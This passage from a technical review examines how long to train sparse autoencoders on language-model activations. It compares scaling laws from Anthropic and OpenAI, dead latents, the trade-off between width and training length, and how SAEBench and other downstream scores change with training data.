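A month later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The lowest loss fell roughly as a power law in compute, so each tenfold increase in compute reduced it by about the same percentage. The best width and the best number of steps also grew as power laws, with width growing somewhat faster. Compute is proportional to width times steps, so the two exponents must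 add up to one, and the exponent for width must be a little above one half. If it were 0.55, the best use of ten times the compute would be 3.5 times as many latents and 2.8 times as many steps. This is close to the even split in Koriagin's experiment, although the model and the SAE design were different. Templeton and colleagues cautioned that the trend might change with more compute.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" used a scaling-laws analysis to choose the number of training steps for its largest SAE, which had 34 million latents. The goal was to minimize training loss for a fixed amount of compute. At the end of training, about 65% of that SAE's latents were dead, compared with 35% for an SAE with 4 million latents and 2% for one with 1 million. Going from 4 to 34 million latents therefore multiplied the width by about 8 but the number of live latents by only about 4.3, from 2.7 to 11.7 million.

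The dead latents took up most of the compute. With the same compute, an SAE with 12 million latents could have trained almost three times as long, though some of its latents would have died too. The 65% may include latents that fire rarely but aren't dead. A latent that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of not firing in the 10 million tokens used for the count.

A sweep over smaller SAEs could easily miss this problem. In April, Anthropic reported that fewer than 1% of latents were dead with its training recipe. If nearly all latents survive in the small runs, the fitted curve reflects the value of an extra live latent, so it will overstate the value of width once most of the new latents die. A longer run might have revived some of the dead latents. Gao and colleagues found that, with their countermeasures, the number of dead latents rose early in training and then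 generally fell. However, Bricken and colleagues found that more of their rarely firing latents stopped firing with longer training, so adding steps may not reliably fix the problem.

Another weakness of the allocation is that Templeton and colleagues ran the sweep at one fixed learning rate. They tuned the rate at several budgets only afterwards, then extrapolated the trend in the rate to the large runs. Anthropic had pointed out in April that tuning the learning rate together with width and length might change the trends.

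### Half the width for twice as long

Halving the width while doubling the training length leaves compute unchanged. In the cases Anthropic reported, this swap barely changed the loss but cut L0 by 30%.

The small change in loss is expected near the best split, because the loss is nearly flat there. Under Koriagin's law, the best split of the compute that trains 64,000 latents on 1.28 billion activations is about 204,000 latents and 401 million activations. Halving that width and doubling the length would raise the unexplained variance by about 1%, from 0.290 to 0.293.

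The change in L0 matters more to someone who reads the latents. The average number of active latents per token fell from 100 to 70. The sum of the activations barely changed, so each active latent must be about 1.4 times as strong on average. The narrower SAE seems to describe the same vectors with fewer, stronger active latents, and it has half as many latents to label.

Anthropic reported this to warn that L0 is unstable and that comparisons based on it need care. It did not recommend narrower SAEs, and it gave no evidence on whether the latents in these cases were easier to interpret. Still, an allocation that is wrong by a factor of two may hardly affect the loss. Within that range, researchers can choose width and training length for other reasons, and training a narrower SAE for longer is reasonable.

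### OpenAI's two regimes

Gao and colleagues distinguish two ways of choosing a training length. One, which they call $L(C)$, is to aim for the lowest error that a given amount of compute can reach. The other, $L(N)$, is to fix the width, meaning the number of latents $N$, and train until the error stops improving by more than a small tolerance.

For TopK SAEs on GPT-4's activations, they fitted

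$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

where $C$ is a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. The error is normalised so that always guessing the average activation vector scores 1. Over the range of their runs, the formula gives:

| Compute, as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining | Error | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| One billionth | 0.409 | |
| One hundred-millionth | 0.353 | 0.056 |
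| One ten-millionth | 0.307 | 0.046 |
| One millionth | 0.269 | 0.038 |
| One hundred-thousandth | 0.237 | 0.031 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 18% of the error above the floor of 0.09. Halving that part of the error takes about 3,800 times as much compute. Each further gain takes more compute, but no point on the curve marks when to stop. The curve also assumes that width grows with the budget. A single run has a fixed width, so its loss eventually flattens out above the curve, and from then on the compute would lower the loss more if it were used to train a wider SAE.

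The floor on reconstruction error surprised Gao and colleagues, since a large enough SAE can in principle reconstruct anything. They suspect that part of each activation vector is close to unstructured noise, which wider dictionaries capture very slowly. When they trained SAEs on 768-dimensional random noise, the error scaled as width to the power −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for GPT-2 small's activations, which also have 768 dimensions.

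The number of tokens needed to train to convergence grew with width $n$, roughly as $n^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4. Doubling the width therefore takes 1.5 to 1.6 times as many tokens. Each token also takes twice as much compute, so total compute rises by a factor of about 3.0 to 3.1. A tenfold increase in width requires 40 to 45 times as much compute.

They also fitted a formula for the error at convergence, which depends on the width $n$ and the number of active latents $k$:

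$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

The second term is the lowest error that extra width can approach for a given $k$. With $k = 32$, going from 32,768 to 65,536 latents lowers the error from 0.474 to 0.445. This 6% improvement takes about three times as much compute, and no amount of width brings the error below 0.199. The negative coefficient on $\ln k \ln n$ means that extra width helps more when more latents are active. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found the same pattern in SAEs trained on vectors that represent scientific abstracts. The error scaled as width to a power between −0.12 and −0.18, and it fell more steeply at higher $k$.

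Compute-optimal training and training to convergence need different settings. The best learning rate for $L(N)$ was about four times smaller than the best one for $L(C)$, so someone who plans a compute-optimal run and then decides to continue to convergence will probably need to lower the rate. Batch size and gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update, strongly affected $L(C)$ but had little effect on $L(N)$. A compute-optimal length found with one training setup may therefore be wrong for another. The number of tokens needed for convergence also varied, from 2.0 to 7.9 billion for one width in the learning-rate sweep.

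### Is it fair to compare loss across widths?

Gao and colleagues call the compute-optimal approach "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs. People use a language model's predictions, so a lower prediction loss benefits them directly, but they use an SAE for its latents and usually don't need the reconstruction. A wider SAE can also pass on more information about each vector with the same number of active latents, and this alone can lower its error.

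Doubling an SAE's width while keeping 32 latents active loosens the bottleneck by about one bit per active latent. The choice of which 32 latents are active can convey about 362 bits in an SAE with 32,768 latents and about 394 bits in one with 65,536. The wider SAE has this advantage whether or not people can interpret its latents.

The extra width may still be useful, since wider SAEs in the same study generally did better on three measures of the latents themselves. They contained better single-latent detectors for 61 classification tasks, simple text patterns explained their latents better, and removing a latent changed fewer of the model's predictions. Templeton and colleagues also found that SAEs with a low loss tended to have interpretable latents. Both findings support using the loss as a rough guide, but neither shows that a given drop in error is equally useful whether it comes from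 more width or more training. Some other downstream measures do not improve with width.

The objection is much weaker when the width stays fixed. Two checkpoints from one TopK run have the same number of latents and the same $k$, so neither has a looser bottleneck. Their errors can be compared fairly in this respect, though error is still only a stand-in for usefulness. The bias arises when researchers use the error to choose between more latents and more training. It biases the choice toward width, and so toward runs that are too short, which is why the compute-optimal length is best treated as a minimum.

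That fits the advice of Gao and colleagues, who would ideally train for a length between $L(C)$ and $L(N)$. They give no formula for choosing the length, and the range can be wide. For 16,000 latents in Koriagin's experiment, 5,000 activations per latent would mean training on 80 million activations, while the gains had almost vanished by 640 million, so the advice leaves an eightfold range.

OpenAI's largest SAE, with 16 million latents, fell inside this range because Gao and colleagues did not have enough compute to train it to convergence. They stopped after 40 billion tokens. The latents that detect the concepts in their classification tasks began to develop only after about 10 billion tokens, so stopping in the first quarter of the run would have saved a lot of compute but missed most of those latents.

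### Why wider SAEs should eventually need proportionally more data

If the number of tokens needed for convergence grows as $n^{0.65}$, each latent gets less data as the SAE gets wider. In a TopK SAE, each token updates mainly the $k$ latents that are active on it, so the average latent receives about $kN/n$ updates from $N$ tokens. The number of updates per latent at convergence therefore falls as $n^{-0.35}$, which is a factor of 2.2 when the width grows tenfold and 11 when it grows a thousandfold.

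Gao and colleagues conclude that the trend must eventually break, because otherwise the number of training tokens per latent would approach zero. In the long run, tokens should grow almost in proportion to width, and doubling the width would then take nearly four times as much compute, instead of three times. They don't estimate the width at which the trend would break.

A later theory suggests that rare features may run short of data sooner than the average suggests. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, ask why the loss follows a power law in width at all. In their simplest model, each latent captures one feature, and a missing feature adds the same error whenever it occurs. The best SAE with $n$ latents then captures the $n$ most common features. If the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional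 to $i^{-(1+a)}$, the error from all the missing ones is

$$\sum_{i>n} i^{-(1+a)} \propto n^{-a}$$

which is a power law. Templeton and colleagues provide some support for the ordering by frequency, since they found that rarer concepts took larger dictionaries to resolve. The model is less hopeful about features that lie on curved surfaces, because these can soak up many latents that would otherwise capture new features.

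The simple model also implies how training length should grow with width, though Michaud and colleagues do not derive this. The rarest feature that $n$ latents can capture has a frequency proportional to $n^{-(1+a)}$, so the number of tokens needed for it to appear a fixed number of times is proportional to $n^{1+a}$. OpenAI's formula for GPT-4 implies an exponent $a$ of about 0.16 when $k = 32$. Doubling the width would then require 2.2 times as many tokens and 4.5 times as much compute, well above the measured factors of about 1.6 and 3.1.

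The two results are compatible if the loss appears to converge before the rarest latents have had enough examples. These latents fire so seldom that improving them changes the average error by less than the tolerance. The calculation assumes that every feature takes the same number of examples to learn, which nobody has established. But if the calculation is roughly right, training to convergence in OpenAI's sense is too short for anyone mainly interested in rare features.

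### How the benefit of width varies between layers

OpenAI fitted its GPT-4 law at a single layer, five-sixths of the way through the model. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) checked whether the benefit of width is the same at other layers. They fitted a separate law at each of the 68 layers across two Gemma 2 models, using 844 SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind.

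The benefit of extra width varied a great deal with depth. Error fell quickly with width near the input and most slowly around the middle layers, and the benefit peaked again about five-sixths of the way through the model. At that depth, the width exponent was within about 0.03 of OpenAI's 0.181 for 50 active latents, so OpenAI's figure may describe one of the more favourable depths. Anthropic trained its large SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. If that model resembles Gemma 2, extra width would have helped less there than OpenAI's law suggests.

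Zaher and colleagues attribute the differences to the shape of the activations, because a few straight directions reproduce a curved surface poorly. In the larger Gemma model, one measure of curvature accounted for 93% of the variation in the exponent between layers. But in real models, curvature tends to rise and fall with the number of dimensions in which the activations vary, so the researchers trained SAEs on 150 artificial datasets to separate the two effects. The number of dimensions mostly determined how fast the error fell with width, and curvature mostly determined how much error remained at the largest width.

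In a law like Koriagin's, a lower width exponent $\alpha$ means that the error due to limited width shrinks more slowly, so more of a growing compute budget should go into width even though widening the SAE helps less. If $\alpha$ were 0.3 instead of 0.486, the best width would grow as $C^{0.61}$. But if the remaining error is a floor caused by curvature, neither more latents nor more training will remove it. Runs at several widths can distinguish these cases, which the loss curve of a single run cannot do.

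The Gemma Scope results provide little evidence about training length, because most layers had SAEs of only two widths and the training lengths did not follow OpenAI's rule. Google DeepMind used 4, 8 or 16 billion tokens depending on the width. Starting from 4 billion tokens for 16,000 latents, growth as $n^{0.65}$ would require about 60 billion for a million latents, almost four times what the widest SAEs received. Undertraining may therefore partly explain why width appeared to have a weak effect. Koriagin and colleagues varied both width and length, but at only one layer of one model. Anyone planning a large run at a new layer has good reason to follow Anthropic's suggestion and do a small sweep there first.

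## Do downstream measures level off before the loss does?

Scaling laws treat the loss as the target, but if the scores that matter to users stop rising earlier, the last part of a long run does little except lower the loss. Two studies have tested this directly, using SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. In both, many scores were close to their final level after 50 million activations, a tenth of the full amount. However, the scores that rose with more data levelled off at about the same pace as the loss-recovered score, and some others got worse. An older result from GPT-4 seems to conflict with both studies, because one score kept improving for billions of tokens.

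### SAEBench checkpoints

An original aim of SAEBench was to show when longer training stops helping in downstream uses. Karvonen and colleagues scored TopK and ReLU SAEs with 16,000 latents, trained on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, at checkpoints after 0, 5, 15, 50, 150 and 500 million tokens. Many measures reached most of their final value by 50 million tokens and improved slowly after that.

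The researchers caution that a small gain in a score may accompany a large improvement in quality, and that longer training may be worthwhile, especially for wider SAEs. They released checkpoints of SAEs with 65,000 latents so others can test this.

Results for an earlier set of SAEs were less uniform. In a December 2024 post, Karvonen and colleagues reported that scores rose on average throughout training, but that the number of tokens needed to reach a plateau varied widely between measures. The automated interpretability score kept rising on average until the end of training. TopK SAEs needed fewer tokens to plateau than ReLU SAEs, but many latents in those ReLU SAEs were dead, which may explain part of the difference. The team later improved its ReLU training and replaced the whole set of SAEs.

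The learning rate in these runs falls to zero over the last 20% of training, starting at 400 million tokens. Only the final checkpoint benefits from this decay, which complicates comparing it with earlier ones. The slow improvement after 50 million tokens may come partly from the decay and partly from more data. An SAE trained for 50 million tokens with its own decay might score higher than the 50-million-token checkpoint, in which case the plateau would come earlier than it seems.

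The sparsity penalty of the ReLU SAEs rises to full strength over the first 5,000 steps, or about 10 million tokens at 2,048 tokens per step. At the 5-million-token checkpoint the penalty is only at half strength, so the change between 5 and 15 million tokens reflects a change in the loss function as well as more training.

### Separate SAEs for each data budget

Ghosh and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each amount of data instead of saving checkpoints from one run. They trained ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs at several levels of sparsity on one layer each of Pythia-160M, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B. For Qwen3-8B they used only the larger SAE width. Each run passed web text through the language model and kept a random 1%, 5%, 10% or 100% of the activations (5, 25, 50 or 500 million). The other settings and the scoring mostly followed SAEBench.

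These are the scores of one of their SAEs, a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B with 16,000 latents and about 80 active per token. Higher is better in every row, including absorption.

| Measure | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million | 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 0.979 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.987 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.815 | 0.833 | 0.835 | 0.821 |
| Sparse probing | 0.732 | 0.787 | 0.729 | 0.765 |
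| Absorption score | 0.947 | 0.928 | 0.950 | 0.907 |
| SCR | 0.352 | 0.366 | 0.356 | 0.354 |
| TPP | 0.047 | 0.043 | 0.050 | 0.039 |
| RAVEL | 0.555 | 0.540 | 0.578 | 0.573 |
| Unlearning | 0.041 | 0.101 | 0.024 | 0.065 |

Loss recovered is the only score that never falls as the budget grows. Sparse probing rises by 0.055, falls by 0.058 and then rises again, which looks more like noise than an effect of data. A single SAE therefore can't show where most of these scores level off.

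To average out some of the noise, Ghosh and colleagues compared each 500-million SAE on Gemma-2-2B with the smaller-budget SAE that had the same width and sparsity setting. They used a paired t-test to check whether the average difference could plausibly be zero. There were 12 ReLU pairs and four BatchTopK pairs. A positive number in the table means the 500-million SAEs scored higher on average, and † marks a p-value below 0.05.

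| 500 million compared with: | ReLU, 5 million | ReLU, 25 million | ReLU, 50 million | BatchTopK, 5 million | BatchTopK, 25 million | BatchTopK, 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | +0.005† | +0.002† | +0.002† | +0.007† | +0.002† | +0.002 |
| Automated interpretability | +0.020† | +0.014† | +0.006 | +0.032† | +0.008 | +0.003 |
| Sparse probing | +0.018† | +0.016† | +0.004 | −0.022 | −0.036 | −0.006 |
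| Absorption score | −0.098† | −0.053† | −0.030† | −0.032 | −0.047 | −0.055 |
| SCR | +0.007 | +0.002 | +0.003 | −0.055 | −0.037 | −0.034 |
| TPP | +0.001† | +0.001† | 0.000 | −0.023 | −0.040 | −0.018 |
| RAVEL | +0.016 | +0.006 | +0.005 | +0.024† | +0.007 | +0.009 |
| Unlearning | +0.009 | +0.002 | −0.008 | +0.060 | +0.044 | +0.047† |

Of the 48 comparisons, 17 have a p-value below 0.05, when chance alone would produce two or three, so the amount of data affects some scores. But two budgets may still differ when the † is missing, particularly for BatchTopK, where a test on four pairs can miss sizeable differences. The pairs also share one model, one layer and one recipe, so the test is weak evidence about other models.

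### Loss recovered and the scores that rise with it

Loss recovered keeps improving between 5 million and 500 million activations, although it seems to level off very early because the total gain is less than 0.01. Averaged over the four BatchTopK settings, the share of performance not recovered falls from 1.7% at 5 million to 1.2% at 50 million and 1.0% at 500 million. Putting a 5-million SAE into the model therefore does about 75% more damage to its predictions than putting in a 500-million SAE, and a 50-million SAE does about 18% more.

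Going from 5 to 50 million activations closes a little over 70% of the gap in loss recovered for ReLU SAEs and 77% for BatchTopK SAEs. The downstream scores that rise with data close similar shares of their gaps: 70% for ReLU and about 90% for BatchTopK on automated interpretability, 78% for ReLU on sparse probing, and 60 to 70% for both on RAVEL. These percentages are rough, because the remaining gaps are small compared with the noise. Still, they give little reason to think these scores level off before loss recovered does.

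The training loss may keep improving after most downstream scores level off. Ghosh and colleagues' results don't include the loss, but in Koriagin and colleagues' replay experiment, explained variance for SAEs with 64,000 latents still rose by 0.035 between 128 and 640 million activations. Reconstruction error therefore fell considerably at a stage when most downstream scores in the other two studies had little left to gain. The comparison is only suggestive, because Koriagin and colleagues used a different language model.

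Automated interpretability scores level off at different points in different models. Ghosh and colleagues ran the paired test only on Gemma-2-2B, but their full results also cover Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B. With ReLU SAEs excluded, the score rose between 50 million and 500 million activations in all 12 settings on Pythia-160M, by 0.025 on average, but fell in all six settings on Qwen3-8B, by 0.012 on average.

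Some of the Pythia SAEs also became sparser with more data, and sparser SAEs tend to have latents that are easier to explain. But the score also rose in all four JumpReLU settings, where the SAEs stayed about as sparse or became less sparse. Someone who chose a budget of 50 million based on Gemma-2-2B would probably have stopped too soon on Pythia-160M.

### Scores that favour smaller budgets

Absorption gets worse with more data in ReLU SAEs. In all 24 ReLU settings on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, the absorption score was lower, meaning worse, at 500 million activations than at 5 million. One wide SAE on Pythia-160M fell from 0.676 to 0.555, 0.510 and then 0.408 as the budget grew. The score had not levelled off by 50 million, and much of the decline came in the later part of training.

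Matryoshka SAEs show the opposite trend, with higher absorption scores at 500 million tokens than at 5 million in nine of ten settings across the three models. The score of one narrow SAE on Gemma-2-2B rose at every step, from 0.948 to 0.993. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs are less consistent. On Gemma-2-2B, scores fell by around 0.15 for those with 65,000 latents and about 80 active per token, but some of the less sparse SAEs improved.

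A good absorption score after training on few activations doesn't show that the SAE has represented the concepts well. An SAE that has seen only 5 million activations may score well because it has few specific latents that could take over cases from the general ones. Similarly, the first ReLU SAEs in SAEBench seemed to suffer little absorption, but Karvonen and colleagues later attributed this to the many dead latents in those SAEs.

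SCR depends on the design in much the same way. It hardly changed for ReLU SAEs. For a wide BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B with about 160 active latents, it fell steadily from 0.337 to 0.202. For a narrow Matryoshka SAE, it rose from 0.404 to 0.455 by 25 million activations and then stayed flat.

TPP is insensitive to the amount of data only in absolute terms, although Ghosh and colleagues call it remarkably insensitive. Most of the ReLU scores on Gemma-2-2B lie between 0.01 and 0.03, so the absolute differences between them are small. In a wide BatchTopK SAE, the score fell from 0.052 at 5 million activations to 0.028 at 50 million and 0.019 at 500 million, a total drop of more than 60%. Chanin advises researchers to stop judging SAEs by SCR and TPP, so neither trend is a strong reason to train for less time.

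Sparse probing scores are also sometimes higher at small training budgets. The score of a JumpReLU SAE on Qwen3-8B with about 175 active latents fell with each increase in budget, from 0.723 to 0.624. But the score of a Matryoshka SAE on the same model rose from 0.662 to 0.705, and the differences for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B were not significant. Karvonen and colleagues found that sparse probing separates SAE designs, widths and sparsity levels poorly because its scores all fall in a narrow range.

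### RAVEL and unlearning

RAVEL scores improved modestly early in training. BatchTopK SAEs trained on 500 million activations scored 0.024 higher than those trained on 5 million, but differences after 25 million were small and not significant. The sparsest narrow ReLU SAE scored 0.374, 0.434, 0.411 and 0.484 as training data increased, so the last tenfold increase may still have helped. For comparison, a method that uses labelled data to learn its own directions scored 0.87 on RAVEL.

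Unlearning scores vary the most, and stopping at 50 million activations looks riskiest for this measure. Between 50 and 500 million activations, the score rose in all four BatchTopK settings, and their average doubled from 0.047 to 0.094. For one wide JumpReLU SAE, it tripled from 0.099 to 0.308. But the score for the sparsest wide ReLU SAE fell from 0.137 to 0.030 over the same range, and one BatchTopK SAE scored better at 25 million than at 500 million.

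The score is the best result over a range of intervention settings, so a small change in the SAE could determine whether a strong setting passes the limit on side effects. Training several SAEs per budget from different random initializations would show how much of this variation comes from chance.

### How many updates did the small-budget SAEs receive?

These results may be better evidence about how much data an SAE needs than about how long to train it. Ghosh and colleagues say they held the number of optimisation steps fixed across budgets and used each selected activation once. These can't both be true at the stated batch size of 2,048, because a single pass over 500 million activations takes about 244,000 steps and a single pass over 5 million takes about 2,400.

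A run of 2,400 steps would also end halfway through the 5,000-step sparsity warm-up. For ReLU SAEs, the reported L0 offers a way to check whether this happened. If the penalty had reached only half its final strength, a 5-million SAE should have about as many active latents as a 500-million SAE with half the penalty. The narrow SAEs on Gemma-2-2B include three suitable pairs:

| Final penalty | L0 after 5 million | L0 after 500 million | L0 after 500 million with half the penalty |
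|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 269.5 | 271.4 | 914.0 |
| 0.04 | 157.7 | 162.6 | 563.8 |
| 0.06 | 83.4 | 84.0 | 271.4 |

The SAEs trained on 5 million tokens are almost exactly as sparse as those trained on 500 million with the same penalty. The penalty had therefore very probably reached full strength in the shorter runs, so they were not simply the first 2,400 steps of the long schedule.

The paper does not make clear how the researchers trained the small-budget SAEs. If they shortened the warm-up to fit, these SAEs received a hundredth of the updates, and the results are direct evidence for short runs. If they kept all 244,000 steps and the batch size, they must have used each activation about 100 times on average. The results would then show that an SAE can be trained on few different activations, as in the replay experiment, but would not be evidence about stopping earlier. Batches of about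 20 activations would allow all 244,000 steps with each activation used once, but would not match the stated batch size.

How the runs sampled activations also matters. A random 1% of a 500-million-token stream includes about ten tokens from each of roughly 490,000 passages of 1,024 tokens, while an ordinary run stopped after 5 million tokens trains on all the tokens from only about 4,900 passages. Tokens from the same passage resemble each other, so the random sample is more varied, and SAEs trained on it may do better than SAEs from a run stopped early. Random sampling saves no computation in the language model, which still has to process all the text.

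The SAEBench checkpoints have neither problem. By 50 million tokens, those SAEs had received about 24,400 updates on an ordinary stream of text. The checkpoints are therefore better evidence that a short run is enough for many measures, while Ghosh and colleagues show in more detail how the measures differ.

### Random or diverse activations

A training set could also be small but well chosen. Ghosh and colleagues compared random sampling with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the activation vector farthest from those already selected. Farthest-point sampling covers more of the space but favours unusual vectors. On Gemma-2-2B, the vectors it selected were on average 29% longer than those in the full stream at 5 million activations and 19% longer at 50 million. Random samples had almost exactly the same average length as the full stream.

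Random sampling was better than farthest-point sampling for most purposes. On Gemma-2-2B, farthest-point sampling lowered loss recovered at every budget, by 0.020 for ReLU SAEs and 0.023 for BatchTopK SAEs at 5 million activations. It also lowered SCR by 0.037 to 0.090, and mostly lowered RAVEL and absorption scores. Its main advantage was in automated interpretability, where it scored higher than random sampling in 79% of the matched comparisons across all models, designs and budgets. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the gain was about 0.026 at each budget.

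Much of that advantage may come from sparsity. BatchTopK SAEs trained on diverse activations had fewer active latents when tested on ordinary text, for example 58 per token instead of 80 at 50 million activations. This is probably because training on unusually long vectors sets the activation threshold too high for ordinary ones. Karvonen and colleagues found that sparser SAEs often score better on interpretability and worse on reconstruction, the same trade-off that farthest-point sampling produced.

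The reported scores allow a rough correction for this. At 50 million activations, one narrow BatchTopK SAE trained on diverse data had 116 active latents and scored 0.811 on automated interpretability. Two SAEs of the same width trained on random data had 80 and 160 active latents and scored 0.835 and 0.778. A straight line between those two scores gives 0.809 at 116 active latents, so the advantage disappears. The same calculation for wide Matryoshka SAEs leaves an advantage of about 0.03, so diverse data may help some designs. Anyone who wants more interpretable latents could first try the simpler option of training a sparser SAE on random data.

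### Probe scores on GPT-4

OpenAI's results seem to conflict with an early plateau. Gao and colleagues tracked SAEs with 128,000, 1 million and 16 million latents during training on GPT-4's activations. For each of 61 classification tasks, they fitted a simple classifier to each latent separately and recorded the lowest prediction loss among them. This score improved throughout training, although the SAEs weren't trained on the tasks. Unlike the SAEBench checkpoints, these SAEs had a constant learning rate, so a final learning-rate decay can't explain the improvement.

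The OpenAI measure also differs from sparse probing in SAEBench. It uses prediction loss, which can improve as a classifier becomes more confident even if its accuracy stays the same. It also tries a classifier on every latent, while SAEBench picks one latent beforehand. Both differences could make the OpenAI score more sensitive to late changes, though Gao and colleagues also call their measure "quite noisy".

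The larger difference is in width. The 10 billion or so tokens before concept latents began to develop in the 16-million-latent SAE are 20 times the length of a whole SAEBench run, but that SAE also had about a thousand times as many latents to train:

| Stage of training | Tokens | Tokens per latent | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEBench, near the plateau | 50 million | 3,050 | 24,400 |
| SAEBench, end | 500 million | 30,500 | 244,000 |
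| OpenAI, concept latents start to develop | 10 billion | 600 | 76,000 |
| OpenAI, end | 40 billion | 2,400 | 305,000 |

The step counts for OpenAI assume its usual batch size of 131,072 tokens. Measured in tokens per latent, OpenAI's longest run ended before many SAEBench scores came close to their final values, so the two results are compatible on that measure.

Counting tokens per latent probably makes that stage look earlier than it was, because the tokens needed for convergence grow more slowly than width. With OpenAI's exponent of 0.65, 10 billion tokens for 16 million latents correspond to about 110 million for 16,000 latents, and the full 40 billion to about 440 million. The two results still differ after this conversion, since the concept latents in the OpenAI SAE developed later than the SAEBench plateau would suggest. By either measure, a plateau at 50 million tokens for a narrow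 SAE is no reason to stop training a much wider one at 50 million tokens.

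## What does a flat downstream score mean?

A downstream score can stop rising during training for three reasons. The SAE may have little of use left to learn, the metric may not detect what the SAE is still learning, or the task may depend so little on the SAE that better latents barely change the result. In the first case, stopping saves compute and loses little, but in the other two, more training may still improve the SAE for other uses.

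### Signs that the useful learning is over

If an SAE had finished learning, more than one score would be flat. Its reconstruction error would hardly fall any further, and the directions of its latents would stop changing between checkpoints. Two SAEs trained from different random starts would not become more similar with extra training. The narrowest SAE in Koriagin and colleagues' replay experiment may have finished learning, since its explained variance rose by only 0.001 between 640 million and 1.28 billion activations.

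Most of the other evidence suggests that learning continues. Chanin trained four SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens, three times as long as the SAEBench runs, and scored them at regular checkpoints. Sparse probing, automated interpretability and the main RAVEL score all kept improving with training, although they fluctuated between checkpoints.

Agreement between SAEs also rises with training. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) counts a latent as matched if its cosine similarity with a latent in the other SAE is above 0.9. For SAEs with 16,384 latents and different random starts, the matched share rose but was still only 0.198 after 200 million activations. Ghosh and colleagues also found that latents became more reproducible with more data.

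A curve can also look flatter than it is. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes a JumpReLU SAE whose explained variance had "plateaued" at 0.80 after 5% of training but ended at 0.86. The unexplained share fell from 0.20 to 0.14 over the rest of the run, a 30% reduction.

### The ceiling in loss recovered

Loss recovered cannot exceed 1, and an SAE can come close to 1 while still harming the model a great deal, because deleting the activations is a lenient baseline. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 with its original activations and 12.0 with zeros in their place. An SAE that recovers 98.2% of the difference gives a loss of 2.18. The extra 0.18 is small compared with 10 but large compared with the differences between good language models, because their loss falls slowly as training compute grows. This is how the largest SAE of Gao and colleagues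 could recover 98.2% and still raise GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with 10% as much compute.

In the invented example, an SAE that did half as much damage would score 99.1%. The gain of 0.9 percentage points would hardly show on a chart from 0 to 100%. Plotting the unrecovered share on a logarithmic scale avoids this problem. When Gao and colleagues varied the width and kept sparsity fixed, the extra prediction loss itself followed a power law in the reconstruction error and did not level off.

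Sparse probing can reach a ceiling too. Chanin tested it by training 35 SAEs, each with 4,096 latents, on artificial activation vectors built from 16,384 known directions. The average cosine similarity between the latents and their matching true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 across the SAEs, so some recovered the directions much better than others. But a classifier using 16 latents detected single features with over 99% accuracy in almost every SAE.

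### Noise in the scores

Many benchmark scores change when researchers rerun the same test on the same SAE, because the test samples texts, latents or classifier settings at random. Chanin ran each evaluation five times on one Gemma Scope SAE and calculated how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. The threshold is about $3.93s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation between repeats.

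The table compares these thresholds with the average gains that Ghosh and colleagues found on Gemma-2-2B between 50 and 500 million activations.

| Score | Smallest reliable difference | Gain, ReLU | Gain, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.016 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.035 | 0.004 | −0.006 |
| RAVEL | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.009 |

Someone who compared one SAE from each budget could not have detected gains of this size in automated interpretability or sparse probing. By Chanin's formula, averaging five evaluations of each SAE would lower the sparse probing threshold from 0.035 to about 0.013, which is still too high to detect the gain.

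Repeated evaluation doesn't remove the variation between training runs, which can be much larger than the variation between evaluations. Over three seeds, the standard deviation for Korznikov and colleagues' fully trained BatchTopK SAEs was 0.026 for sparse probing and 0.049 for RAVEL, but only 0.001 for explained variance. RAVEL's low threshold in the table is therefore misleading for comparing separately trained SAEs.

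More varied tasks help. SAEBench now includes a second version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. Chanin found this version the most reliable downstream score, with a threshold of 0.004 for one latent, but it still separated variants of the same SAE design poorly.

A score can also look flat because two trends cancel out. In Chanin's long runs, the targeted probe perturbation (TPP) score rose with training in all four SAEs when the test zeroed ten latents or fewer, and fell in all four when it zeroed 50 or more. With 20 latents, the setting that Karvonen and colleagues emphasise, the score changed by between −0.017 and +0.014 per billion tokens.

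### What the tests leave out

The original sparse probing tasks in SAEBench cover concepts such as the language of a text, a person's profession or the topic of a news story. These concepts are common in web text, so an SAE trains on many examples of them early. If each classifier uses one latent, even the version with 113 tasks uses at most 113 latents, or 0.3% of a dictionary of 32,768. None of these tasks is likely to depend on a feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens, which an SAE may need hundreds of millions of tokens to learn.

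Korznikov and colleagues showed that an SAE can miss most of the features in its training data even when its overall error looks good. They built artificial data from 3,200 known features whose frequencies varied widely, and trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs with 3,200 latents each. Explained variance was about 0.71 for all four. The TopK SAEs recovered 43% of the features, but the other three designs each recovered only 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

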